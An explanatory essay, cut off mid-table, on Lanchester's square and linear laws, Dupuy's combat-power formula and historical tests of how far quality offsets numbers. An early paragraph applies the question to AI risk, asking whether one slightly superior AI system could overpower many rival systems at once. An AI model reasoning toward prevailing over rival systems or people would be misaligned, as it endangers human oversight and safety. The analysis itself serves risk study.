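# How far quality can make up for numbers: combat estimates from Lanchester, Dupuy and Biddle, and their use for rival AI systems

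## What does it mean for quality to make up for numbers?

Military strength depends on both quantity, which is how many troops, vehicles or ships a side has, and quality, which is how well they fight. Larger forces usually win, but smaller ones have beaten them often enough that soldiers and scholars have long wanted to know how much quality offsets a given disadvantage in numbers. If a force is outnumbered three to one, how much better must it be to have an even chance of winning, and better at what? Governments implicitly answer that question whenever they choose between a small, expensive army and a large, cheap one.

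The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz made an early estimate in *On War*, written in the early nineteenth century. In the battles of modern Europe, he counted only two victories over an enemy at least twice as large, both won by Frederick the Great of Prussia: Leuthen, with about 30,000 men against 80,000, and Rossbach, with 25,000 against 50,000. Napoleon lost at Leipzig with 160,000 against 280,000. Clausewitz concluded that even the most talented general could hardly expect to beat an army twice the size of his own. But he also thought that European armies had become much alike in equipment, organisation and skill, so his limit of about two to one applies to armies that differed mainly in spirit and generalship, and is a poor guide when one side has much better weapons or training.

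People who study the risks of artificial intelligence ask a version of the same question. An AI system might be dangerous to people who have no AI help of their own, yet face many other systems almost as capable as itself. The question is then whether a small lead over each of them would be enough against all of them together. War is one of the few fields in which anyone has tried to measure how far quality can make up for numbers.

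### Weapons, skill and force employment

"Quality" covers at least three things. Weapon quality is what the equipment can do in competent hands, such as its range, accuracy, rate of fire and protection. Skill is what people can do through training, education and experience, and most writers include morale and leadership in it. Force employment is the doctrine and tactics by which a force uses its people and weapons. Two armies with the same tanks and equally good crews will get different results if one hides its tanks behind a ridge and the other lines them up in the open.

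Most of the estimates come from the work of three people. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, wrote equations during the First World War that relate each side's losses to the other side's numbers and weapons. Trevor Dupuy, a retired US Army colonel and historian, used the results of real battles to estimate how much better one army had fought than its enemy. Stephen Biddle, an American political scientist, argued in his book *Military Power* (2004) that force employment, meaning how an army uses its troops and weapons, largely decides how much numbers or technology count.

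Studies of combat divide quality in different ways. Lanchester (1916), in *Aircraft in Warfare*, thought that weapons suited mathematical treatment very well but that training and morale could not be put into an equation. Biddle's category of force employment, as summarized in the Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016), includes skill, experience, morale and leadership as well as tactics. Biddle and Long (2004), in the statistical study *Democracy and Military Effectiveness*, instead treated the education and similar traits of a country's soldiers as deeper causes that probably lead to good or bad tactics. They did this partly because they had data on the traits but not on the tactics used in each battle. Some of what such a study credits to skill may therefore be force employment.

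Planners still have to produce a single number. *Combat Power Analysis is Combat Power Density* (Zanella, 2012) describes a spreadsheet that US Army officers were still using in 2011. It multiplies the number of units of each type by their current strength (100% for a fresh unit) and by a fixed weight for the type, then adds up the results. Officers assess other advantages, such as leadership, separately and don't include them in the total, so two battalions of the same type and strength get the same score even if one is better led.

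In Vietnam, the American command put a figure on quality. *An Examination of Force Ratios* (Christian, 2019) recounts that its staff counted one US Army battalion as equal to two Viet Cong battalions and one Marine battalion as equal to three, so 13 Army and 4 Marine battalions equaled 38 Viet Cong battalions. A reader cannot tell from that total whether the extra 21 battalions stand for training, helicopters or artillery. The American commander, William Westmoreland, later gave up a target of ten counterinsurgents for each insurgent and settled for three, reasoning that artillery and air power would make up the difference. Christian found no evidence that anyone had calculated how much they would contribute.

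### Four measures that are easy to confuse

Suppose that 100 Blue soldiers fight 300 Red soldiers, and that in the first hour Blue loses 10 and Red loses 30.

The **force ratio** is the number of troops, vehicles or other units on one side divided by the number on the other. Here it is 3 to 1 in Red's favour.

The **loss-exchange ratio** is the losses a side inflicts divided by the losses it suffers. Blue's is 30 divided by 10, or 3.

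The **attrition-rate advantage** is the rate at which one unit of the better side inflicts losses, divided by the same rate for the other side. In the hour, each Blue soldier inflicted 0.3 Red losses (30 divided by 100) and each Red soldier inflicted about 0.033 Blue losses (10 divided by 300), so Blue's advantage is 9. This measure combines lethality and toughness, because a better rifle raises Blue's rate, and armour or good cover that keeps Blue soldiers alive lowers Red's.

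The **strength multiplier** is the number of enemy units that one unit of the better side offsets. Suppose 100 Blue soldiers fight 300 Red ones, and after an hour each side has lost a tenth of its force. Red still outnumbers Blue three to one, 270 to 90, so neither side is gaining and Blue's strength multiplier is 3.

Lanchester used the last test, equal fractions lost. He imagined 500 men with magazine rifles losing 100 men while fighting 1,000 with single-shot breech-loaders, who lost 200. Because each side had lost a fifth of its men, he counted the two forces as equally strong. In his example, the loss-exchange ratio is 2, the attrition-rate advantage is 4 and the strength multiplier is 2.

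In both examples, the attrition-rate advantage equals, by definition, the loss-exchange ratio times the force ratio. A loss-exchange ratio is therefore hard to interpret on its own. A side that inflicts two losses for each one it suffers has a larger attrition-rate advantage if it is outnumbered than if the sides are equal in size. How far that advantage makes up for numbers depends on the kind of fighting. Under Lanchester's square law, which applies when soldiers aim at individual enemies, the strength multiplier is the square root of the attrition-rate advantage. Under his linear law, which applies to one-to-one fights and unaimed fire, the multiplier equals the advantage.

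So "twice as good" can describe quite different armies. The table applies the square law to 100 Blue soldiers.

| What equals 2 | What happens in the fight | Red soldiers that 100 Blue soldiers match |
|---|---|---|
| Attrition-rate advantage | Each Blue soldier inflicts losses twice as fast as each Red soldier | about 141 |
| Loss-exchange ratio at even odds | 100 meet 100, and Red loses two for each Blue loss | about 141 |
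| Loss-exchange ratio against three to one | 100 meet 300, and Red loses two for each Blue loss | about 245 |
| Strength multiplier | 100 meet 200, and both lose the same fraction | 200 |

In the third row, Blue's soldiers are six times as effective as Red's and kill two for every one they lose, but Blue is still losing because it can match only 245 of Red's soldiers and faces 300. Lanchester gave a similar example, in which one man with a machine gun can do as much damage as sixteen riflemen but replaces only four of them in an aimed firefight. The enemy fire that would have been spread over four men now falls on him alone, so he lasts a quarter as long.

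### Position, terrain, surprise and where the troops are

Suppose next that the 100 Blue soldiers were in trenches. A well-known planning rule holds that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength. The research organisation RAND gave a version in 1992, quoted by the Dupuy Institute (2009), in which attacker and defender lose equal fractions of their forces at three to one when the terrain is mixed and the defences are prepared. The invented fight had the same result. If the rule is right, two armies of identical soldiers would have produced it, and the trenches account for the whole multiplier of 3. If Blue had got the same result while attacking prepared Red positions, the multiplier for its soldiers or their methods would have to be well above 3.

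Analysts disagree about how much a defensive position is worth. The same Dupuy Institute article compares the RAND version with a 1958 US Army manual that umpires used to assign losses in training exercises. Under the manual, an advancing force with five times the enemy's combat power would lose about a fifth as many soldiers as the enemy. If the same pattern held at three to one, the attacker would lose a third as many soldiers as the defender, whereas under RAND's rule it would lose three times as many. Part of this ninefold gap may come from the manual's unit, since "combat power" can already include an allowance for cover, while RAND's rule states the cover separately. Umpires did allow for cover. According to Christian, under the 1955 edition a unit generally needed a three- or four-to-one superiority of fire before it could advance, and five to one or more when the defenders had cover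 and a clear field of fire.

Dupuy built this kind of accounting into a formula, which the Dupuy Institute's *Dupuy's Verities* (2019) gives as

P = S × V × CEV

P is combat power, and S is the strength of the force, with its weapons scored for firepower. V stands for circumstances such as terrain, posture and surprise, and CEV, the combat effectiveness value, is Dupuy's multiplier for how well the force fights. In 1987, Dupuy argued that lists of outnumbered winners mean little until someone has allowed for the circumstances, and that once this is done, the side with more combat power always turns out to have won. The "always" is somewhat suspect, because Dupuy derived the CEV from the results of battles, so a surprising result can be put down to superior quality after the event. It still seems right to allow for circumstances first and attribute what is left over to quality, but any mistake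 about the circumstances then ends up in the estimate of quality. If an analyst values a trench at 1.5 and it was really worth 2, the soldiers in it will look a third better than they were.

Uncorrected headcounts predict victory poorly. Christian reports that a US Army study, using a database of 601 battles fought between 1600 and 1973, found force ratios an inadequate predictor of victory. He concludes that the Army should stop using them or modify how it does. A narrower reading is that the raw ratio leaves out too much to be used alone.

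The ratio of numbers also depends on which troops are counted. Lanchester took an army of 50,000 that fights 40,000 men and then, in a separate battle, another 30,000. All the soldiers are equally good and equally well armed. Under the square law, the 50,000 destroy the first army with 30,000 men left, so they meet the second at even numbers. They are outnumbered seven to five over the whole campaign, but not in either battle. If the two opposing armies joined first, their 70,000 men would have nearly twice the fighting strength of the 50,000. Lanchester's historical example was Napoleon near Verona, who dealt with two Austrian armies before they could combine.

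Clausewitz advised any general who lacked superior numbers overall to create local superiority at the decisive point. He attributed such victories to sound judgement of the opposing commander, forced marches and the nerve to leave only a small force facing one enemy while attacking another. These are also forms of quality, because they are part of force employment. But an analyst who compares whole armies will wrongly credit their effect to the soldiers' fighting ability, and one who counts only the troops in contact will miss it altogether.

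### Firefights, battles and wars

An estimate of quality is also specific to a level of fighting. Dupuy distinguished six levels, and the Dupuy Institute's *The Hierarchy of Combat* (2019) describes them in his own words. Units range in size from the squad (around ten soldiers) through the company (a hundred or two) and the battalion (several hundred) to the division (ten thousand or more).

| Level | Who fights, and for what | Usual length |
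|---|---|---|
| Duel | Two individuals or two fighting machines | A few minutes |
| Action | Squads up to battalions, for a tactical objective | Minutes or hours, never over a day |
| Engagement | Companies up to divisions, each with a mission | One or two days, rarely over five |
| Battle | Major forces, each trying to accomplish its mission and block the enemy's | A few days to several weeks |
| Campaign | A series of operations in one theatre, for one strategic objective | Several months, sometimes a year |
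| War | States, factions or coalitions, for political or economic ends | Days to generations, usually months or years |

A firefight is a duel or an action in this scheme. A duel ends when one side can no longer shoot or chooses to stop. Dupuy defined the end of engagements and larger combats by missions, so casualties matter only to the extent that they stop a side from carrying out its mission. A force can therefore inflict more casualties than it suffers and still lose the battle, or the reverse. Biddle and Long mention the American defence of St. Vith in 1944. German troops eventually overran the town, but the defenders had delayed the German advance, so each side got part of what it wanted.

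Their other cases include political results. In 1973 Egyptian forces crossed the Suez Canal, and the Israelis ended up encircling Egypt's Third Army, but the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, gained standing in the Arab world. In the Tet offensive of 1968, the Viet Cong failed to set off the uprising they wanted and suffered losses that nearly destroyed them as a military force. But the offensive damaged support for the war in the United States, which helped the Viet Cong in the longer run.

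Biddle and Long measured effectiveness by the loss-exchange ratio in battle because "victory" and "defeat" are hard to define. They report that using other measures, including ground gained, did not materially change their results. They did not extend the measure to wars, which a militarily ineffective state can win if it is resolute enough. The American planners' figures for Vietnam have the same limit. They rated a battalion as worth two or three of the enemy's in combat, but did not show how many battalions North Vietnam would keep sending or how long American voters would put up with the war.

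## How much better must an outnumbered force be in theory?

Lanchester's equations cover only the fighting, not the politics. They predict which side wins a battle that continues until one side is gone, given the size of each force and the rate at which each soldier inflicts losses. According to *The Fiske Model of Warfare*, a letter in an operations research journal, the American naval officer Bradley Fiske anticipated Lanchester's best-known result in a prize essay of 1905.

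Suppose Blue has 100 soldiers and faces ten rivals with 100 soldiers each. The rivals' soldiers are equally good, but worse than Blue's. Together the rivals form Red, with 1,000 soldiers, so Blue needs a strength multiplier of 10 for an even fight. To get that multiplier, Blue needs an attrition-rate advantage of anywhere from 10 to 100 or more, depending on how the rivals fight.

### Aimed fire and the square law

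Let B and R be the numbers of Blue and Red soldiers still fighting. Each Blue soldier puts b Red soldiers out of action per hour, and each Red soldier puts r Blue soldiers out of action, so Blue's attrition-rate advantage is b/r. If everyone shoots at individual enemies, each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting:

dB/dt = −rR

dR/dt = −bB

The left-hand sides are the hourly changes in each force, and the minus signs mean that both shrink. The equations assume that every soldier on both sides is in action, aims at a target, knows when it is out of action, and quickly finds another (Atkinson, Kress and MacKay, 2021, *Targeting, Deployment, and Loss-Tolerance in Lanchester Engagements*).

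Dividing Blue's equation by Red's removes time and leaves dB/dR = rR/(bB), or bB dB = rR dR. Adding up these small losses over the whole battle (integrating) gives

bB² − rR² = constant

Because this quantity never changes sign, only one side can reach zero. Blue wins if bB² is larger than rR² at the start, and Red wins if it is smaller. This is the square law, in which a force's fighting strength is the rate at which one soldier inflicts losses times the square of the number of soldiers. The two sides are even when

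b/r = (R/B)²

A side outnumbered N to one therefore needs an attrition-rate advantage of N², so Blue, outnumbered ten to one, needs an advantage of 100. Taking the square root of both sides of the equation gives R/B = √(b/r), the square-root rule for the strength multiplier.

The square arises for the same reason that Lanchester's machine gunner could replace only four riflemen. At ten to one, each Blue soldier lasts a tenth as long as in a duel and has to put ten enemies out of action in that time, so he must work a hundred times as fast.

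With an advantage of exactly 100, Blue would destroy all ten rivals but would itself be wiped out. Panchev and Vitanov (2008), in *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts*, therefore correct the usual statement of the law, saying that the smaller side needs an advantage of more than N². With an advantage of 101, Blue would win with 10 soldiers left, and with 200 it would have 71.

Under this law, a small advantage in quality offsets an even smaller disadvantage in numbers. A side with a 20% attrition-rate advantage can offset only about 10% more enemies. *Fight the power* (Johnson and MacKay, 2015) gives the case of soldiers who are 30% better but face 20% more enemies. They lose, because 1.2 squared is 1.44, which is more than 1.3. The larger side can also win with few losses. If Blue's soldiers were no better than Red's, the ten rivals together would destroy all 100 of Blue's soldiers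 and lose about 5 of their own 1,000.

Analysts can easily count quality twice when they use the square law. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, describes planners who multiply 20 tanks by a "fighting power" of 30, add 1,000 troops and enter the total in the square law as 1,600 units. This squares the tanks' quality as well as their number, when only the number should be squared. By the same mistake, an analyst could count 100 Blue soldiers with an attrition-rate advantage of 10 as 1,000 soldiers and call a fight against 1,000 Red soldiers even, when Red has ten times Blue's fighting strength.

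### Duels, unaimed fire and the linear law

Lanchester thought that ancient battles had worked differently. Men with swords fought along a line, one against one, and a general who brought up twice as many men could not get twice as many into contact. Suppose that 100 pairs are fighting at any moment and that waiting Red soldiers step forward to replace the fallen. Blue loses 100r soldiers an hour and Red loses 100b. The ratio of losses stays at r/b however many Reds are waiting, so the constant quantity is now

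bB − rR

and the sides are even when b/r = R/B. Under this linear law, a side outnumbered N to one needs an advantage of only N, which for Blue is 10.

Unaimed fire leads to the same law by another route. When gunners shell an area without seeing individual targets, a shell hits twice as many people if twice as many are there. Each side's losses then depend on its own numbers as well as the enemy's:

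dB/dt = −rRB

dR/dt = −bBR

Dividing one equation by the other cancels the numbers and again leaves r/b. Atkinson and colleagues point out that b and r now have a different meaning, because they are rates per enemy present.

An analyst has to know how a battle was fought before estimating quality from its casualties. At Blue's break-even point in the sword fight, ten Reds fall for each Blue. Dividing each side's kills by its total number of soldiers would give Blue a 100-fold advantage per soldier, because nine in ten Reds are standing idle. Counting only the soldiers who are fighting gives the figure of 10. The same correction is needed with unaimed fire, because each Blue shell lands among ten times as many targets as each Red shell.

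The linear law also assumes that Blue's shells fall on all its enemies together. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (Cangiotti, Capolli and Sensi, 2021) models one army dividing its unaimed fire among several allied armies. In this model, if Blue sends a tenth of its fire at each of ten rivals while all ten fire at Blue, the advantage Blue needs rises from 10 back to 100. Unaimed fire therefore doesn't help an outnumbered side much if its enemies stand far apart.

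Commanders can sometimes choose which law applies. In one of Lanchester's examples, 100 men with machine guns face 1,200 riflemen, and each machine gun does the work of 16 rifles. At long range, where both sides fire at areas, the machine gunners are stronger by 1,600 to 1,200. If the riflemen charge and lose half their number on the way, the 600 who arrive can aim at individuals, and under the square law they are stronger by 360,000 to 160,000. The larger force should therefore close in, even if it takes heavy losses, and the smaller one should try to stop it.

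### Beating the enemy in parts

Napoleon's method near Verona was to beat the enemy one part at a time, which soldiers call defeat in detail. Under the square law, Blue loses as much fighting strength in each battle as the enemy brings to it. The strength Blue loses over a series of battles is therefore the sum of the squares of the sizes of the enemy's parts, which is smaller than the square of its total size.

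Ten rivals fighting together have a strength of 1,000², or 1,000,000. Two groups of five have 500² + 500², or 500,000, and ten rivals fought one at a time have ten times 100², or 100,000. Dividing these by Blue's 100² gives the attrition-rate advantages Blue needs to match them, which are 100, 50 and 10. MacKay proves that splitting an enemy into N equal parts cuts its fighting strength N-fold. Blue's losses are uneven, though. With an advantage of exactly 10, it loses 5 soldiers to the first rival and has only 32 left when it meets the tenth.

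Nelson's plan before the battle of Trafalgar in 1805, which Lanchester analysed, shows how much this can be worth. Nelson expected to have 40 ships against 46. He meant to send 32 of them against the 23 ships in the rear half of the enemy line, while the other 8 kept the front half from turning back to help. In a single fleet action the square law favours the enemy by 2,116 to 1,600. In the attack on the rear it favours Nelson by 1,024 to 529. If the 8 ships had fought the other 23 to the end and lost, each side would have had about 22 ships left, which turns a clear defeat into an even fight. (The actual fleets were smaller.)

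The gain depends on one side staying together while the other is divided. MacKay notes that if both sides split in half and fight two identical battles at the same time, the result is the same as in one big battle. Blue also needs the waiting rivals to do nothing while it fights the others.

So far Blue has lost firepower with every soldier. A single ship or aircraft may instead keep firing at its full rate until the hit that finishes it. Suppose that Blue is one such fighter, that each of the ten rivals is another, and that all of them can absorb the same amount of damage. Call that amount 1. A rival does r damage per hour and Blue does b, so Blue needs 1/b hours to destroy a rival if it attacks them one at a time. Ten rivals fire during the first of these periods, nine during the next, and so on. Blue takes damage of

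(r/b) × (10 + 9 + 8 + … + 1) = 55 × r/b

and survives if this is less than 1, so it needs an attrition-rate advantage of more than 55. For N rivals the sum is N(N+1)/2. Toughness counts as much as firepower here. A fighter that hits 11 times as hard and can absorb 5 times as much damage also has an advantage of 55.

| How the ten rivals fight | Advantage needed by a force that weakens as it takes losses | Advantage needed by one fighter that keeps its full firepower |
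|---|---|---|
| All at once | 100 | 55 |
| Two groups of five, in turn | 50 | 30 |
| One at a time | 10 | 10 |

An indivisible fighter that faces ten rivals at once and spreads its shots evenly needs a 100-fold advantage, because all ten keep firing until the end. It needs little more than half that if it concentrates its fire.

### Limits on how many can fight at once

Often all ten rivals are present but only some can reach the fight, a case between facing all ten at once and facing them one at a time. Atkinson and colleagues model a force that can put only a fixed number of soldiers in action and replaces each loss immediately from its reserve. In their formula, Blue needs an advantage of N² × (2v − v²), where v is the share of the enemy that can fight at once. With N = 10, Blue needs an advantage of 75 if half of Red can fight at once, and 19 if a tenth can.

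Halving the number of enemies in action therefore reduces the quality Blue needs by only a quarter. The 19 that Blue needs against a line of 100 with a reserve is nearly twice the 10 it needs when the rivals come one at a time, although it faces 100 soldiers at the start in both cases. This is because a rival fighting alone shrinks as Blue wears it down, while reserves replace the line's losses and keep it at 100 until they run out.

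Terrain can make v very small. According to Atkinson and colleagues, 6 Syrian tanks beat an Israeli force of 30 at Ein-A-Tinna in Lebanon in 1982. The terrain had forced the Israelis into a single column, so only one of their tanks could fight at a time. In the open, the Syrians would have needed an attrition-rate advantage of 25 under the square law. Against one opponent at a time, the formula gives a required advantage of 1.6.

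Johnson and MacKay explain the Wagon Box Fight of 1867 in a similar way. About 30 American soldiers and civilians behind a ring of wagons held off around 1,000 Sioux, who attacked up a narrow ravine where the men in front kept those behind from shooting. The Americans also had new breech-loading rifles and several thousand rounds of ammunition, so the ravine alone doesn't explain the result.

Wasted fire has a comparable effect. Atkinson and colleagues show that Blue must double its attrition rate, from 100 to 200 times Red's, if it can't tell which enemies are already out of action and keeps shooting at all the original targets. If Red has this problem instead, Blue's rate needs to be only 50 times Red's.

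The same model implies that a commander who receives extra units and has room for them should always send them into action at once. Real commanders hold back reserves, and Davis (1995), in *Aggregation, Disaggregation, and the 3:1 Rule in Ground Combat*, a report for RAND, explains that some of the main reasons lie outside the equations. An army without reserves is extremely vulnerable if the enemy happens to break through somewhere, and the equations leave out chance events of this kind.

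### From one sector to a whole theatre

Davis mainly examines how many local battles add up to a campaign. He starts from the three-to-one planning rule, which under the square law implies that a defender in prepared positions has a ninefold attrition-rate advantage. He then asks what force ratio the attacker needs across the whole theatre.

In his central case, scaled to a defender with 300 units, the defender keeps 100 in reserve and puts 40 in each of five sectors. The attacker has 490 units and also keeps a third in reserve. It uses about 107 to tie down the defenders in four sectors and sends the remaining 220 into the fifth, where it outnumbers the defence 5.5 to 1. There the defender's advantage of 9 means the attacker loses 36 units for every 22 it destroys. Each loss is about 7% of that side's total force, so the two sides are even at a theatre-wide force ratio of only 1.6 to 1.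 The calculation assumes that losses in the four quiet sectors are negligible.

Davis gets theatre ratios between about 1.2 and 2.1 under other reasonable assumptions. When the defender's positions give it no advantage, as in mobile warfare, the break-even ratio falls to 0.8 or 0.9, so an attacker with fewer troops overall can win.

The attacker's concentration loses most of its value if the defender can move reserves and troops from idle sectors to the threatened point before the battle there is over. A larger force therefore benefits from its numbers only to the extent that it can bring them together in time. Davis expects reserves to arrive fairly quickly but thinks that moving troops from other sectors could easily take ten times as long. His reasons include terrain, supply, confused intelligence, disagreements between commanders, and the difficulty of coordinating a coalition whose members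 hold different sectors.

### Laws between linear and square

Real fighting usually mixes aimed fire with unaimed fire, and open ground with bottlenecks. Analysts often represent the mixture with an exponent, here called k, between 1 and 2. The constant quantity becomes

bBᵏ − rRᵏ

so a side outnumbered N to one needs an attrition-rate advantage of Nᵏ. With k at 1.5, Blue needs about 32 against its ten rivals. Davis reports that two of RAND's theatre models used an exponent of about 1.6, which gives 40. The modellers took that figure from loose fits to historical data and approximate theoretical arguments, and exponents fitted to individual battles vary far more widely.

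Crowding can also produce an intermediate law. *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat* (2019) gives equations in which each extra attacker adds almost a full share to the enemy's losses while the attacking group is small, and almost nothing once it is large. Combat therefore shifts from the square law to the linear law as groups grow. If so, the tenth rival adds less than the second did, and an estimate based on a fight at two to one will exaggerate how much better the outnumbered side must be at ten to one.

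MacKay describes another way for a badly outnumbered force to escape the square law. With very good weapons and targets everywhere, it may inflict losses as fast as it can find enemies, while most of the enemy can't bring their weapons to bear. The early fighting then follows the linear law even though both sides are using aimed fire. MacKay adds that the square law takes over as targets become scarce, so the smaller force can be winning for a long time and still lose.

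### Morale, retreat, manoeuvre and chance

Lanchester's basic equations assume that both sides fight to the last soldier, but armies normally give up much earlier. Atkinson and colleagues add a point at which each side quits. If the ten rivals quit after losing a fifth of their soldiers and Blue fights to the end, Blue needs an attrition-rate advantage of 36 instead of 100. If the rivals fight to the end and Blue quits after losing half its soldiers, Blue needs 133. When both sides quit after losing the same fraction, the effects cancel and Blue again needs 100. So morale can matter as much as weapons, but only the difference in morale counts, and the equations cannot predict it.

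Manoeuvre is harder to add to Lanchester's equations. Epstein's *The Calculus of Conventional War* argues that they miss the basic dynamics of warfare. In their basic form, a losing force can't fall back to reduce its losses or give up ground to gain time. Davis accepts that the equations describe most combat badly and uses them only to make simple points. He thinks that a defender's ability to break off a battle, gather its forces and fight again elsewhere can be worth more than prepared positions. On that view, the calculation leaves out a skilful army's largest source of advantage, so 100, 55 and 10 are better treated as answers about particular kinds of fight than as forecasts.

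In the equations, two sides at the break-even point wear each other down to nothing together. Lanchester noted that this balance is unstable, because any small lead tends to grow. Davis accordingly describes the break-even force ratio as a 50% chance of winning. The 2019 paper on chance in combat adds that a weaker side can win only if luck first brings the two sides level, after which either has about an even chance. The probability of an upset is therefore about half the probability that they ever draw level. Among thousands of soldiers, good and bad luck mostly average out, but a single fighter facing ten rivals can lose to one lucky hit early on, whatever its advantage.

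## Do real battles follow Lanchester's laws?

Lanchester supported his laws with reasoning and a few worked examples, but no statistics. Later analysts tested them by following one battle from day to day and by comparing the totals from hundreds of battles.

The day-by-day tests usually start from a general pair of equations:

dB/dt = −rRᵐBⁿ

dR/dt = −bBᵐRⁿ

Here m is the exponent of the side that is shooting and n is the exponent of the side under fire. Setting m = 1 and n = 0 gives the square law, and m = 1 and n = 1 gives the linear law for unaimed fire. Analysts also test a logarithmic law, with m = 0 and n = 1, in which each side's losses depend only on its own size. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating, as before, gives the exponent k:

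k = 1 + m − n

So k is 2 under the square law, 1 under the linear law and 0 under the logarithmic law. At odds of N to one, the smaller side still needs an advantage of Nᵏ, but the advantage is now the loss-exchange ratio that side would get at equal numbers. When k is 0, the smaller side needs no advantage, because a force ten times as large loses ten times as many soldiers.

### Iwo Jima

Engel (1954), in *A Verification of Lanchester's Law*, tested the square law on the American capture of Iwo Jima from Japan in 1945. He had daily figures for American landings and casualties. For the Japanese, he knew only their numbers at the start and end, and that no troops joined or left during the battle. He used the square-law equations to estimate Japanese strength on the days between, and the American strength he then calculated closely matched the records. Samz (1972), in *Some Comments on Engel's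 "A Verification of Lanchester's Law"*, revised some of the data and still found a close fit.

In *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law Using Battle of Iwo Jima*, Stymfal (2022) tested a very large number of other exponents and loss rates on Engel's data. The scores below are R² values, which measure how closely a model follows daily American strength, with 1 being a perfect match.

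| Model | k | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Square law | 2 | 0.994 |
| Linear law | 1 | 0.903 |
| Logarithmic law | 0 | 0.941 |
| Best fit with free exponents | 2.05 | 0.995 |

The square law fits best of the three, but a fairly wide range of other exponents also gives an R² above 0.99. A high R² can be weak evidence here. In the logarithmic law's fit, the Japanese lose about half of their remaining men every day, which would leave almost none of the 21,500 defenders after ten days of a 36-day battle. The fit still has an R² of 0.94 because the test covers only American strength, which rose as reinforcements landed and then declined.

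The choice of law also changes the estimate of quality. In the square-law fit, each Japanese soldier inflicted losses about five times as fast as each American, which gives a strength multiplier of about 2.3. In the linear-law fit, the multiplier is 1.0. Both figures include the value of the defenders' positions as well as their skill.

### The Ardennes, Kursk and Inchon

Some other campaigns have better records for both sides, and the simple laws fit them less well. Studies of the German counter-offensive in the Ardennes in December 1944 reached three different conclusions. *Finding the Important Factors in Battle Outcomes* (Yigit, 2000) recounts that Bracken combined troops, tanks, other armoured vehicles and artillery into one weighted total for each side and fitted the first ten days. The linear law fitted best in all four versions of his model. Fricker then used the whole campaign, added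 air sorties and fitted the equations by a different method, and found that none of the basic laws matched the data. *Fitting Lanchester's square law to the Ardennes Campaign* (Hung, Yang and colleagues, 2005) returned to the square law but added two factors to improve the fit, one for tactics and one for the time at which the fighting shifted.

Bracken estimated that Allied soldiers were individually more effective than German soldiers when he counted only combat troops, but equally effective when he included support troops.

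The battle of Kursk, between German and Soviet forces in July 1943, was similarly hard to fit. Clemens found that the logarithmic law fitted better than the linear or square law, though none of the basic equations gave the best fit. Turkes, and later Lucas and Turkes, tried many combinations of exponents and loss rates. Das reports in *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* that many different models fitted Kursk about equally well, and that none of the three simple laws consistently fitted both Kursk and the Ardennes. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model*, point to loss rates that changed during the battle, perhaps because of terrain and changes in tactics.

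Hartley and Helmbold (1995), in *Validating Lanchester's square law and other attrition models*, found that a square law with constant coefficients did not fit the campaign from Inchon to Seoul in the Korean War. The fit improved when they split the campaign into three battles of about a week each. But a model in which each side lost a constant number of soldiers per day in each battle, regardless of the size of either force, fitted just as well. They concluded that the square law was neither proven nor ruled out.

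It is easy to see why these tests struggle. Under the general equations, the ratio of Blue's losses to Red's is

(r/b) × (R/B)ᵏ⁻¹

An analyst can therefore estimate k only if the force ratio changes during the battle. Suppose it shifts by 10% over two weeks. Under the square law the ratio of losses should also shift by 10%, and under the linear law it should stay the same. An attack, a halt or a change in the weather can easily change daily losses by more than 10%. At Iwo Jima the force ratio changed enormously because the Japanese force was almost wiped out, but the daily Japanese figures needed for a good test are missing. Fitting models to total strength hides this problem, because each day's strength is mostly the previous day's. Liang and colleagues score their models on each day's losses instead, which is a harder test.

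### Casualties across hundreds of battles

Comparing many battles gives a much wider spread of force ratios. The formula for the ratio of losses still applies, so plotting that ratio against the force ratio on logarithmic scales should give a line with slope k − 1. The slope is 0 under the linear law and 1 under the square law, where the more heavily an army is outnumbered, the greater its losses are relative to the enemy's.

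The Dupuy Institute's *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (2018), a reprint of a 1977 article by the physicist Janice Fain, reports that D. Willard tried this in 1962 on land battles fought between 1618 and 1905. (Fain's text assigns a slope of 0 to the square law and 1 to the linear law, but her equation implies the reverse.) Willard's slopes ranged from −0.27 to −0.87, and most were around −0.5. At −0.5, an army outnumbered four to one would have a loss-exchange ratio twice as good as at even numbers. Willard concluded that the results did not justify using Lanchester's equations for large battles. He also found that force ratio predicted the winner poorly.

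Fain repeated the calculation for 60 engagements in Italy in 1943 and 1944, most of which lasted two or three days, and got a slope of −0.59. The force ratio accounted for only about 7% of the variation in the loss ratio.

Christopher Lawrence's *Comparing Force Ratios to Casualty Exchange Ratios* (Dupuy Institute, 2018) plots the same two quantities for 243 battles from 1600 to 1900 and 628 engagements from 1904 to 1991. Lawrence saw mostly noise in both sets. Lanchester argued that modern weapons made concentration more valuable. If he was right, numbers should matter more in the later set, but Lawrence found no significant difference between the two.

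Lawrence does say that the only curve one could draw through the points is a hyperbola, which is the shape the square law gives for equally good soldiers. Under that law, an attacker with three times the defender's numbers would suffer a third of the defender's losses. But the shape is weak support for the law. Even if the ratios of numbers and losses were unrelated, the points would have a similar outline if most battles were fairly even and few were lopsided in both. Lawrence thinks that numbers affect losses indirectly, by helping to decide who wins. Winning then affects the casualty counts, which include prisoners.

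A general with better troops or a strong position is more willing to fight while outnumbered, so the smaller armies in these databases are probably better than average or better placed. That would make numbers appear to matter less than they do, so a negative slope does not mean that extra soldiers are harmful.

Fain's article contains a partial check on this explanation. Analysts had already rated both sides in her 60 engagements for weapons, terrain, posture and, where the records allowed, training, morale and leadership. When she replaced headcounts with these ratings, the slope changed from −0.59 to +0.47, which makes k about 1.5, between the linear and square laws. But the ratings rest partly on judgement and still accounted for only about 9% of the variation, and Fain thought using them somewhat distorted Lanchester's idea.

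She also found that the better-fitting law seemed to depend on the defence. Troops attacking fortified positions lost men roughly as the square law predicts, while the defenders' losses were closer to the linear law's prediction. That makes sense if the defenders could see their targets and the attackers could not, though she called these conclusions very tentative.

### Who wins at which odds, and the three-to-one rule

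Victory is a cruder measure than casualties, but it is more clearly related to numbers. The table below shows the percentage of battles that the attacker won, with the number of battles in brackets. Draws count as failures to win. The first three columns of figures combine narrower bands from the Dupuy Institute's tables, and the last combines narrower bands from Yigit's thesis.

| Attackers per defender | 1600–1900 | US Civil War only | 1904–1991 | Yigit, 1620–1973 |
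|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 54% (94) | 14% (14) | 39% (88) | 51% (144) |
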